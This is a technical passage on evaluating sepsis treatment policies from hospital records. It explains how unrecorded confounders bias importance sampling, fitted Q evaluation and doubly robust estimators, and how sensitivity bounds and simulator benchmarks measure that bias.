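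The records show how 10 of the patients fared without the drug, but not how the other 90 would have. The policy's mortality could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 90 would have died untreated, to 92%, if all of them would have. The estimate of 20% comes from assuming that the doctors' choice was unrelated to the patients' prospects.

Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. A simple version of their argument uses two hospitals where a treatment works only in patients with an unrecorded trait.

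| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the trait | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Share treated, with the trait | 40% | 60% |
| Share treated, without the trait | 60% | 40% |
| Treated patients | 48 | 48 |
| Treated patients who respond | 24 | 24 |
| Response if doctors treated everyone | 60% | 40% |

If untreated patients do equally well at both hospitals, the two databases look the same, and a researcher cannot work out from them whether treating everyone would help 60% of patients or 40%. In Kausik and colleagues' proof, this ambiguity recurs at every step, so the gap in total reward between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of steps.

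### How the error grows over a stay

An unrecorded trait that lasts for the whole stay distorts offline evaluation more, because it can influence every decision in the same direction. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which treatment has no effect. In medical terms, suppose half of the patients are resilient and will live, and the other half will die, whatever doctors do. At each step, doctors give an intensive treatment to two thirds of the resilient patients and one third of the others, because they can see who is strong enough for it, but the records do not show resilience.

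Always treating and never treating would both have a survival rate of 50%. WIS uses only the patients whose treatments matched the policy throughout, and gives these estimates:

| Number of decisions | Estimated survival, always treat | Estimated survival, never treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

Among patients whom doctors always treated, the ratio of resilient patients to others doubles with each further decision. Over six decisions, a moderate preference for treating resilient patients is enough to make a useless treatment appear to cure people.

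Clinicians who use hidden information well can also make a policy that lacks it look better than the clinicians themselves. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) simulate a patient whose hidden condition is favourable half of the time. An aggressive treatment adds 2.5 to the reward when the condition is favourable and subtracts 3.5 when it is not, for an average of −0.5. A moderate treatment averages zero, and a conservative one always subtracts 1.1. The simulated clinician can see the condition and uses it in 30% of decisions, giving the aggressive treatment if it is favourable and the moderate one if not. In the other 70%, the clinician chooses among the three at random.

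In the resulting records, patients mostly receive the aggressive treatment when it suits them, so it appears to gain 0.67 per decision, and the moderate treatment to lose 0.59. The clinician averages −0.22, so always treating aggressively looks much better, but its true average is −0.5, which is worse than the clinician's. A standard learning algorithm trained on these records chose the aggressive treatment every time.

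### A simulated sepsis ward

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced a simulator of sepsis care for comparing offline estimates with a policy's true value. Later researchers have often reused it. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each with a few levels, such as low, normal and high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step, the clinician can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off.

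A patient dies if at least three of the four vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is −1 for death, +1 for going home, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

Oberst and Sontag simulated a clinician who knew everything about the patients, including who had diabetes, and who followed the best possible policy but departed from it at random in 5% of decisions. They recorded 1,000 patients and deleted glucose and diabetes from the data. They then estimated how patients moved between the remaining states and learned the best policy under those estimates. They assumed that any treatment missing from a state's records led to death, so the learned policy never chose a treatment that had not been tried in that state.

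They evaluated the policy by WIS and by simulating patients from the estimated model, then ran it in the real simulator. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions and includes a second experiment in which the learning algorithm could see every variable.

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinician | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Policy, WIS on the training patients | 0.61 | 0.58 |
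| Policy, WIS on 1,000 new patients | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Policy, estimate from the model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Policy, true value | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the two variables hidden, the model-based estimate was more than one point too high on a scale from −1 to 1. A researcher who had only the offline estimates would have replaced a good clinician with a policy under which more patients died than went home.

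However, hidden variables explain only part of this. The policy also did badly when nothing was hidden, since 1,000 patients provide little information about 1,440 possible states. The effect of hiding the variables is clearest in the WIS estimates on new patients, which were too high by 0.15 with full information and by 0.59 without it. But the 95% intervals for these estimates covered most of the scale, and Oberst and Sontag say it is hard to determine how much each cause contributed.

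### Looking for suspicious cases

Oberst and Sontag's main proposal was a way to find out why an estimate is so favourable. They simulated what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. The method infers which chance factors could have produced the recorded course, keeps them fixed, and replays the stay with the policy's treatments. This differs from predicting the outcome for a new patient who starts in the same condition, because the recorded course reveals something about the patient's luck or constitution.

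The replay requires an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a patient ended up in condition 2, and the probabilities of four possible conditions depend on the treatment as follows.

| Condition | Probability under the recorded treatment | Probability under the policy's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Oberst and Sontag show that, under the policy's treatment, one mechanism with exactly these probabilities would have put the patient in condition 3 and another in condition 4. Even a randomized trial could not distinguish the two mechanisms, because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

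They rule out condition 3 by assuming *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, a patient's outcome can change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor than that of the recorded outcome. Condition 3 became less likely while condition 2 stayed the same, so a switch to condition 3 makes little sense. A mechanism with this property, the Gumbel-Max model, chooses the next condition as

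$$s' = \arg\max_j \left[\log p_j + g_j\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of condition $j$ under the treatment and the $g_j$ are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. For each recorded transition, the researchers draw values of $g_j$ that are consistent with what happened. They then replace $p_j$ with the probabilities under the policy's treatment and see which condition has the highest total.

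In one study, researchers replayed each of 1,000 patients five times in simulation and sorted them by recorded outcome and most common simulated outcome. About 10% had died in the records but went home in most replays. These are the cases worth having a doctor review, because the doctor can read the full chart and judge whether the simulated recovery is believable.

In one example, the policy would have stopped treatment even though the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several steps, a problem that a doctor with the chart would spot immediately. All five replays of the case under the policy ended in discharge because the model had no glucose data, and patients whose other three vital signs were normal had usually gone home when the clinician stopped treatment.

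The replays did not correct the overall estimate, which was about as optimistic as before because it used the same model. The method also depends on the reviewer having information that the model lacked. If the chart omits the reason for a treatment, a doctor reading it years later may find the simulated rescue plausible.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used the same simulator with diabetes as the hidden factor. Replays that ignored diabetes gave inaccurate values, especially for diabetic patients. Four fifths of the simulated patients do not have diabetes, so a model fitted to everyone mostly describes patients without it.

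### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Since researchers cannot measure a hidden factor, they can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. This is *sensitivity analysis*. A common version limits how far the factor can shift the odds of treatment. Write $u$ for the hidden factor, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ for the treatment probability that researchers estimate from the records, and $\pi_b(a \mid s, u)$ for the probability given everything the clinician knew. The assumption is that

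$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\left(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\right)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,\left(1-\pi_b(a \mid s)\right)} \;\le\; \Lambda .$$

With $\Lambda = 1$ there is no hidden influence. A larger $\Lambda$ allows more. The limit means that a patient's correct importance weight is the estimated one multiplied by an unknown number between

$$\alpha = \pi_b + \frac{1-\pi_b}{\Lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta = \pi_b + \Lambda\,(1-\pi_b),$$

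where $\pi_b$ is short for $\pi_b(a \mid s)$. These multipliers must average one. Researchers then choose the multipliers that make the policy look as bad as possible.

For the 100 patients, the recorded chance of going untreated is 10%. With $\Lambda = 2$, a patient's true chance could be from 5% to 18%, and the multipliers range from 0.55 to 1.9. In the worst case, each of the two untreated patients who died gets a multiplier of 1.9, so together they represent 38 patients in 100 instead of 20.

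| Limit on hidden influence ($\Lambda$) | Lowest possible mortality | Highest possible mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 11% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 9% | 47% |
| 3.5 | 7% | 65% |
| No limit | 2% | 92% |

At $\Lambda = 2.5$, the worst-case mortality under never treating equals the 47% mortality under the doctors' own care. The apparent advantage of never treating therefore holds only if no unrecorded sign could move a patient's chance of going untreated from 10% to below 4% or above 22%. Doctors who can see that a patient is recovering would easily move it further than that.

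The data cannot determine $\Lambda$. To judge which values are plausible, Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest removing one recorded variable at a time, estimating the treatment probabilities again, and measuring how much the odds change. In MIMIC-III sepsis data, the odds changed by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and 2.48 in 99%. These figures are a useful guide to $\Lambda$ only if the unrecorded reasons for treatment are no stronger than the recorded ones. Preprocessing had also mixed the original measurements together, so they could not compare a hidden factor with a specific measurement such as blood pressure.

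### When a hidden factor affects one decision

Namkoong and colleagues apply this reasoning to sequences of decisions. They limit the odds ratio of treatment between any two patients who have the same records but different hidden factors, and call the limit $\Gamma$. $\Gamma$ is roughly the square of the corresponding $\Lambda$. Because a hidden factor that influences every decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, they consider cases where it influences only one decision, at a known time.

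Their example is the decision to start antibiotics when a patient arrives. An emergency doctor told them that this decision is often influenced by unrecorded factors that also affect survival. They assume that the care team's later decisions follow standard protocols, using recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

A simple worst-case bound would divide every positive return by $\Gamma$ and multiply every negative one by it. This is too pessimistic, because it treats every patient as an unfavourable case at once. Namkoong and colleagues require the hidden adjustments to average one among patients with the same history and treatment, as in the table above. They find the worst case by fitting a regression that counts errors unequally. If $z$ is the weighted return minus the prediction, the penalty is

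$$\ell_\Gamma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,z^2 \ \text{ if } z \ge 0, \qquad \ell_\Gamma(z) = \tfrac{\Gamma}{2}\,z^2 \ \text{ if } z < 0.$$

Poor outcomes count $\Gamma$ times as much, which lowers the prediction to the level that a hidden factor of that strength could produce. The other decisions get ordinary importance weights.

They tested the method on Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with stays of at most five steps, and compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients whose hidden factor favoured recovery, so standard estimates exaggerated the drug's benefit. The true $\Gamma$ was 5, and the new method could show that starting antibiotics was better for any assumed limit up to 5.6. The simple bound could show this only up to 1.75.

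In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, clinicians used unrecorded impressions to decide at week 12 who would receive a speech device. Standard estimates favoured a plan that adapted to each child's progress, even when that plan was worse. Under the worst-case bound, a $\Gamma$ of 2 could explain the apparent advantage. When the adaptive plan really was better, its advantage held up to a $\Gamma$ of 4.2.

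These results depend on the simulated doctors having no private information after the confounded decision. That assumption is reasonable for the first dose of antibiotics but fits fluids and vasopressors poorly, because doctors adjust them repeatedly while looking at the patient. The method also uses importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about 10 steps, while a three-day sepsis record has 18 steps.

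### Why the bounds widen over many steps

If a hidden factor can influence every decision, the possible errors multiply from step to step. Suppose clinicians choose the policy's treatment half of the time, and take $\Lambda = 1.42$ from the MIMIC-III comparison. At each step, the correct ratio could be 0.85 to 1.21 times the estimate. After 18 steps, a patient's correct weight could be anywhere from about one eighteenth of the estimate to 31 times as large. With $\Lambda = 2.48$, the upper limit is more than 20,000 times the estimate. Researchers could make almost any policy look good or bad by choosing weights within those limits.

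The bounds are much narrower if the hidden factor is *memoryless*, meaning that its value at each step depends only on the patient's current recorded state and chance. A brief episode of pain that nobody charted might qualify. Such a factor cannot keep pushing a patient's treatment in one direction except through changes that the records show. Researchers can then calculate the worst case one step at a time, starting from the end of the stay.

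Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, measured how much the memoryless assumption matters. He compared his bounds, which use it, with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which do not, in four small test problems where a hidden factor affected only the first decision. In a 20-step problem, the estimated value was −15.7 for the policy being evaluated and −18.2 for the existing policy. The lower bound was −16.0 with the assumption, which still showed an improvement, and −64.5 without it, which was too low to be useful. The two methods define the strength of confounding differently, but even with the same numerical limit for both, the bounds without the assumption were unusable in two of the four problems.

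Bruns-Smith points out that hidden factors in medicine are almost always persistent. Frailty, poverty and undiagnosed chronic illness do not change every four hours. The bounds that are narrow enough to use therefore rely on the assumption that hidden factors do not persist, which is often false for hospital patients.

Hidden factors that persist over time cause a separate problem for fitted Q evaluation. Kausik and colleagues prove that its estimate can be wrong by a large share of the range of possible values, even if clinicians never took the hidden factor into account. The current recorded state no longer summarises the patient, so the model combines people with different prospects. Importance sampling avoids this particular error because its weights require only the clinicians' choices.

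### Testing and relaxing the assumption

Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that researchers can partly test whether hidden factors are memoryless. If a hidden factor persists, earlier states and treatments help predict what happens next, even when the current state is known. Under some technical conditions, if they don't help, the factor is memoryless.

In MIMIC-III sepsis data, the two previous four-hour periods improved predictions and earlier ones did not, so the researchers added those two periods to the state. They describe the test as a guide to choosing the state, and it cannot rule out a remaining persistent factor. Adding history also reduces overlap, because fewer patients share the same longer history.

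They then learned policies that maximise the worst-case value. As they raised $\Lambda$ from 1, the policies left fewer patients untreated, gave fluid alone less often, and used more vasopressor. The drop in untreated patients fits the example of the 100 patients, because a doctor's unrecorded judgement could easily explain good outcomes without treatment. The researchers present this as an illustration, not medical advice, and no trial has tested the policies.

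In their simulation with a hidden condition, where the true outcomes could be measured, the worst-case method did better than the standard algorithm but worse than the simulated clinician. Over five decisions, the standard algorithm's policy scored −2.34, the worst-case method's best policy scored −1.57, and the clinician's choices averaged about −1.1. Always giving the moderate treatment would have scored zero. The hidden condition tended to persist from one step to the next, which violated the method's assumption. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) takes a related approach, estimating how much uncertainty hidden factors add and allowing for it during learning.

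*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* does not require a choice of $\Lambda$, because it places no limit on the strength of hidden factors. It assumes that a new, independent hidden factor appears at each step and affects only the current treatment and the next state, with any lasting effects passing through the recorded state. If clinicians gave a treatment to 30% of patients in some state, the records contain the next states of those patients, but the other 70%, if treated the same way, could have moved to any state that the researchers consider possible. Working backwards through the stay gives the exact lowest and highest values consistent with the records.

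For the single decision about the 100 patients, this gives a range of 2% to 92%. Over several steps, the range can widen further. If clinicians agree with the policy 30% of the time at each of three steps, and an untreated or differently treated patient could have died at any of them, the guaranteed survival rate is at most 2.7%. These bounds don't overstate what the records establish, but they can support a new policy only where clinicians already mostly do what it recommends.

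An unrecorded factor that stays fixed throughout a stay can be easier to handle than one that changes slowly, because it affects the whole stay in a consistent way. Kausik and colleagues sort patients into groups according to how their condition changes after treatment, estimate the policy's value in each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. On Oberst and Sontag's simulator with diabetes hidden, this estimate was considerably more accurate than one that ignored diabetes. The method needs long records, a known number of groups, and groups that respond differently enough to tell apart. The simulated stays had 60 steps, more than three times as many as a three-day sepsis record.

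## Predicting outcomes with a fitted model

Importance sampling uses data only from patients whose recorded treatments resemble the new policy's throughout their stay, and there are few such patients. A fitted model can learn from single decisions, so if a doctor acted as the policy advises for four hours and then did something else, the model can still learn from those four hours. Researchers train it on recorded steps to predict what follows a given dose in a given state, then use it to estimate what the policy would achieve.

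A fitted model doesn't require an estimate of how often clinicians choose each dose, so it avoids the errors that multiply in the importance weights. But it has to predict outcomes correctly for the policy's doses, including those that clinicians rarely gave.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Most of these methods estimate a *Q-function*, $Q(s, a)$, which is the average return of patients who are in state $s$, receive dose $a$ now, and follow the new policy from the next step on. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE), which estimates this function by repeated regression. Its inputs are the new policy, a type of model such as a neural network, and the recorded steps, each with a state $s$, a dose $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It works as follows.

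1. Start with any model $Q_0$, for example one that predicts zero for everyone.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target from the previous model:
$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k-1}(s', a').$$
If the stay ends at this step, the target is just $r$.
3. Fit a new model $Q_k$ that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$ with the smallest squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ reaches a chosen number $K$.

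The model's training target uses the reward and next state from the patient's record but the next dose $a'$ from the new policy, so records of clinicians' care can be used to estimate the new policy's value. That estimate is the model's predicted return under the policy's dose, averaged over patients' first recorded states.

If $Q_0$ is zero, the first round predicts only the next reward, the second round predicts the return over two steps, and so on. Sepsis studies usually give one reward at the end of the stay, so information about survival moves back one step in each round. In a three-day stay with four-hour steps, it takes 18 rounds to reach the first step.

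For example, suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure at the first of two decisions. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 100 of them and fluid to the other 900. By the second decision, the pressure is normal in 60 of the vasopressor patients and 440 of the fluid patients, a total of 500, and still low in the other 500. The new policy gives everyone a vasopressor first, then stops it if the pressure is normal and continues it if the pressure is still low.

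| State at the second decision | Policy's treatment | Patients who received it | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure (500 patients) | No drug | 50 | 45 |
| Low pressure (500 patients) | Vasopressor | 100 | 60 |

The first round of FQE estimates that the policy's treatment leads to a return of 90 in patients with normal pressure and 60 in patients with low pressure. The second round uses the 100 patients who received a vasopressor first, and gives 60 of them a target of 90 and the other 40 a target of 60. The policy's estimated value is $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 60 = 78$.

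If the clinicians' second choice depended only on the pressure, about 14 of the 1,000 patients received the policy's treatment both times, and weighted importance sampling (WIS) would rely on those 14. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns from 100 patients at the first decision and 150 at the second, and most of those 150 had started on fluid.

### What a shared state assumes

FQE gains this information by assuming that patients in the same recorded state have the same prospects, however they got there. That assumption is doubtful in the example, because a patient whose pressure is normal after fluid may do well without drugs, while one whose pressure is normal because of a vasopressor may collapse when the drug stops.

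Of the 50 untreated patients with normal pressure, about 6 had received a vasopressor first and 44 had received fluid. Suppose 2 of the 6 and 43 of the 44 survived. The table stays the same, and FQE still gives 78. But under the new policy, every patient with normal pressure would have reached it on a vasopressor, and only a third would survive, so the policy's true value is $0.6 \times 33 + 0.4 \times 60 = 44$. Importance sampling would be right on average because it compares whole sequences of treatment, but its estimate would come from 14 patients.

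Researchers can correct this error by adding the current vasopressor dose to the state. The estimate for the relevant patients then depends on 6 records, so describing patients more fully brings back the lack of overlap. Persistent conditions missing from the records cause the same kind of error, and researchers cannot add those to the state.

### Simulating patients

In *model-based evaluation*, also called the approximate-model method, researchers can fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the new policy in it, instead of learning returns directly. One part of the model predicts the next state from the current state and dose, and another predicts the reward. The simulation starts from recorded first states, applies the policy's doses step by step, and averages the returns. If patients fall into a limited number of states, the transition model is a table of transition frequencies.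 The developers of the AI Clinician built such a table to simulate patients.

Predicting continuous measurements requires a regression. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers commonly predict only the average change in each measurement, because simulating the randomness adds noise and requires many more runs. But the average may not match any real patient. If a treatment leaves half of patients with a mean arterial pressure of 50 mm Hg and the other half with 80, the average is 65, which is the recommended target. The simulated patient then does well, although half of the real patients are in shock.

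Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. Researchers have to decide how many steps to simulate. They often use the typical length of recorded stays, but a policy that worked would change that length by sending patients home earlier or keeping them alive longer.

### Correcting a model with recorded outcomes

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a fitted model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Statisticians first developed the idea for other problems, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. For a single decision, each patient contributes

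$$\hat V(s) + \rho\left(r - \hat Q(s, a)\right), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s)\, \hat Q(s, a').$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the predicted return under the new policy. The term in brackets is the error of the model's prediction for the dose the patient received, and the importance ratio $\rho$ gives this error more weight if the policy would choose that dose more often than clinicians did. For a whole stay, the calculation starts from the end with $D_T = 0$ and works backwards:

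$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\right).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_0$ over patients. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, it reduces to per-decision importance sampling. If the model is exact, the corrections average to zero.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate approaches the true value if either the model of clinicians' choices or the model of outcomes is correct. But the correction can use only outcomes that are in the records. For the earlier policy that withholds treatment from very ill patients, WIS gave a survival rate of about 90% instead of the true 74%. If the database contains no untreated very ill patients, an outcome model might predict that they survive 40% of the time, as treated ones do. With no recorded outcomes to correct that prediction, the doubly robust estimate is 80%, the same as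 the clinicians' survival rate.

If the database does include one untreated, very ill patient, that patient has a weight of 990. The estimated survival rate is then 40% if the patient died and 139%, which is impossible, if the patient lived.

Both models can mislead when the records omit some of the reasons patients were treated. For the 100 patients whose records looked alike, importance weighting estimated 20% mortality without treatment, but the true figure was 65%. An outcome model trained on the same records also predicts 20%, so the doubly robust estimate is 20% too. Both models describe the records correctly, so their agreement doesn't show whether the records are missing a reason for treatment.

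Even a perfect outcome model doesn't remove the problem of long stays. Jiang and Li show that a good model reduces the variance that comes from clinicians' choices of dose, but not the variance that comes from chance in patients' responses and outcomes, which the weights still magnify. Suppose every patient has an 80% chance of survival, chance decides the outcome at the last of 18 steps, and clinicians agree with a deterministic policy 70% of the time at each step. With 19,275 patients and a perfect model, the standard error is 7 percentage points for the doubly robust estimate and 16 for ordinary importance sampling. If clinicians agree half of the time, the standard errors are 148 and 330. Researchers with a perfect model would do better to use its predictions without the weighted correction, but they can't know that it is perfect. Jiang and Li also prove that in some settings no unbiased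 estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust estimator.

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if researchers also fit the outcome model, like the policy, on patients other than those they use for the correction. Otherwise the model's errors on those patients would look too small, because it was fitted to their outcomes.

### Weighting states instead of histories

Researchers can also avoid the product of ratios, as in Liu and colleagues' stationary importance sampling, by estimating how often the new policy would bring patients into each state, regardless of the path. Let $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the share of patients who are in state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. The *density ratio* is

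$$\omega_t(s) = \frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s)}, \qquad V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_b}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \omega_t(s_t)\, \rho_t\, r_t\right].$$

The weight on each reward is now the product of two factors, one for the state and one for the current dose, however many steps came before. In the example with two decisions, the policy would bring 60% of patients to normal pressure and clinicians brought 50%, so the density ratio for that state is 1.2. Clinicians left 1 in 10 of these patients untreated, so each untreated patient has a weight of $1.2 \times 10 = 12$. Under ordinary importance sampling, those who matched the policy at both decisions would have a weight of $10 \times 10 = 100$, and the rest of this group would have zero. Patients with low pressure who receive a vasopressor have a weight of 4 instead of 50. The estimate is 78, the same as from FQE.

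The records don't show how often the new policy would produce each state, so researchers have to infer it. They use a balance condition: the ratio for a state at one step must equal the average of $\omega_t(s_t)\,\rho_t$ over the recorded patients who arrive there from the step before,

$$\omega_{t+1}(s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\omega_t(s_t)\,\rho_t \mid s_{t+1} = s'\right].$$

With many different measurements, hardly any two patients are in the same state, so researchers need a fitted model for the ratio too. Averaging controls the weights, and it depends on the same assumption as FQE, that patients in the same state are interchangeable whatever happened to them before. In the example where normal pressure depended on the drug, the density-ratio estimate is also 78 instead of 44.

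The method also needs overlap in states. If the records contain no patient with little fluid and a high vasopressor dose, the denominator of the ratio for that state is zero. If they contain only a few, the ratio is large and uncertain. Voloshin, Le and colleagues note in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often cannot verify this overlap in practice. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a density ratio with a fitted value function in an estimator that is accurate if either of them is. An accurate ratio can therefore make up for a poor model, but if the records lack patients in the states the policy would lead to, both the ratio and the value function have to extrapolate.

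### How a prediction error travels backwards

In FQE, the regression is fitted to the doses that clinicians gave, but its targets use the model's predictions for the doses the policy would give. When the two differ, the model has to extrapolate. Its prediction becomes part of the target for the previous time step, so the next round of fitting treats any error in it as part of an observed outcome. Repeated rounds carry the error back, step by step, to the patient's arrival.

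Testing the model on new patients reveals little about its errors on rarely given doses, because clinicians chose those patients' doses too. A model can predict outcomes well for the test patients and still be badly wrong for a dose that almost none of them received.

Le and colleagues prove a bound on FQE's error that shows what matters. With enough data and enough rounds, it is roughly

$$\left|\hat V - V\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\;\sqrt{\beta}\; d.$$

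The *concentration coefficient* $\beta$ measures distribution shift by how much more often some policy could produce a combination of state and dose than it appears in the records. If a combination could be 100 times more common than in the records at every future step, $\beta$ is 100 and the bound is ten times wider than with no shift. $d$ measures how far the chosen type of model is from being able to represent each round's targets. The first factor grows with the effective length of the stay and is nearly 2,000 at a discount of 0.99 per step. The bound is a worst case, so real errors can be much smaller. But researchers generally cannot measure $d$, and the bound is useless if $\beta$ is infinite, which happens when the records lack combinations of state and dose that the policy would produce.

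### Why a well-chosen model can still fail

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) examines, under favorable conditions, whether a good enough model would solve the problem. It assumes that the true Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the patient and the dose, so that a simple linear model can be exactly right, and that the records cover all the features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression on a modest number of patients would give accurate predictions for a single decision, even for a very different group of patients.

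They proved that this is no longer true for a sequence of $H$ decisions. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to tell a policy with a value of 0 from one with a value of 1.

A version of their construction with eight features shows why. At each step, the records contain four types of patient but never a fifth. The fifth type's features are a blend of the other four types' features, and in this problem its true value is exactly twice the average of their values. One of the two treatments turns any recorded type into the fifth type at the next step, and patients of the fifth type never change type. The researchers want to know how a patient who starts as the fifth type will do.

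They begin at the last step, where they can estimate the average value of the four recorded types from data. Suppose this estimate is off by 0.001. To value the fifth type, they double the estimate, so the error becomes 0.002. One step earlier, recorded patients who receive the treatment turn into the fifth type, so the estimates for them are also off by 0.002. The researchers double the average again to value the fifth type at that step, which raises the error to 0.004, and the error keeps doubling with each earlier step.

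Over 18 steps, the error grows by a factor of $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. An error of one millionth at the last step becomes 0.26 at the first. The number of records needed is roughly $4^{18}$, about 69 billion, compared with about 4,000 for a 6-step stay.

The linear model is correct and every feature varies widely in the records, so the usual checks would find nothing wrong even though the combination is missing. Something similar can happen in sepsis, where the records contain many patients on high doses of vasopressor and many who received little fluid, but few with both. A model can learn the effect of each separately and still have little basis for predicting the outcome when they are combined.

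The theorem covers every possible method. Wang and colleagues built a second version in which the only reward comes at the end and the transitions are random, as in most sepsis studies. They show that a correct type of model and varied records are not enough to guarantee a good estimate, so a researcher needs further reasons to trust one. Their proof does not establish that sepsis is as hard as their construction.

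They describe two such reasons. One is that the new policy stays close to the recorded care. Their bound on the squared error of the standard linear method contains a product of factors, one per step, that compare the features under the policy's doses with the features in the records. Over 18 steps, the product is 5.6 if each factor is 1.1, about 1,500 if each is 1.5, and 262,000 if each is 2.

The other reason is *completeness*. A model is complete if, whenever a function it can represent is used to predict patients' value at the next step, it can also represent the resulting expected value one step earlier. Each round of regression can then fit its target without distortion, and the number of records needed no longer grows exponentially, provided that they cover the features well. A table with one entry for each state and dose is always complete, but it has no data from which to estimate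 the value of a combination that no patient had. Researchers have no general way to confirm that a neural network trained on dozens of measurements is complete.

### Choosing among policies in a simulator

Tang and Wiens compared these methods on a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, where they could compute each policy's true value. They simulated 10,000 patients for learning and 10,000 more for evaluation, with treatments chosen at random. They learned 96 policies by varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the length of training, and scored each policy with each method. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

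The rank correlation between estimated and true values measures how well each method ranked the 96 policies. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one.

| Method | Rank correlation with the true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Model-based simulation | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimator, which combined the two methods that ranked policies best, did worse than either. The policy it scored highest was sometimes more than 0.5 below the best one on a scale from −1 to 1. The learning algorithm's own predictions of its policies' values were a much worse guide, with a rank correlation below 0.3. The best policy was usually among the five or ten that each estimator scored highest.

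FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of models for each policy. With 20 rounds and 96 policies, that is 1,920 regressions, while WIS needs only one model of clinicians' behaviour for all 96. Tang and Wiens therefore used WIS to select the top 24 policies and FQE to choose among those. This matched or improved on FQE alone with roughly a quarter of the computation, except with very few patients, such as 500, where WIS was too noisy to make a good first selection.

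A method can rank policies well even when its estimates of their values are wrong. Model-based simulation ranked policies fairly well even though it scored nearly every one close to zero. Ranking is enough for choosing among candidates, but before a hospital replaces its current practice, it needs to know whether the best candidate is better than its own doctors.

The conditions were also favourable. Random treatment gives every option an equal chance in every state, which is the best possible overlap, and the models had data on everything that affected the patients. When Tang and Wiens evaluated policies on data from a nearly optimal simulated clinician who explored little, their choices of policy were slightly worse. They note that real data also have missing values, noise and longer sequences. FQE also overestimated the value of policies in Frost and colleagues' insulin simulation when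 they grouped the records into long windows.

### A benchmark of 33 estimators

Voloshin and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 33 estimators in eight environments. These ranged from graphs with a few states to a car-racing video game with 1,000-step episodes, in which the model's only input is the screen image. The researchers varied the episode length, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the gap between the two policies. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the estimates with the average return from 10,000 runs of the evaluation policy.

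No estimator was consistently best. MAGIC, which uses importance weights for part of a sequence and a fitted model (here FQE) for the rest, came within 10% of the best result most often, but in only 30% of conditions. FQE alone did so in 23.7% of conditions, a density-ratio method in 19.0%, and a weighted doubly robust estimator with FQE in 17.8%.

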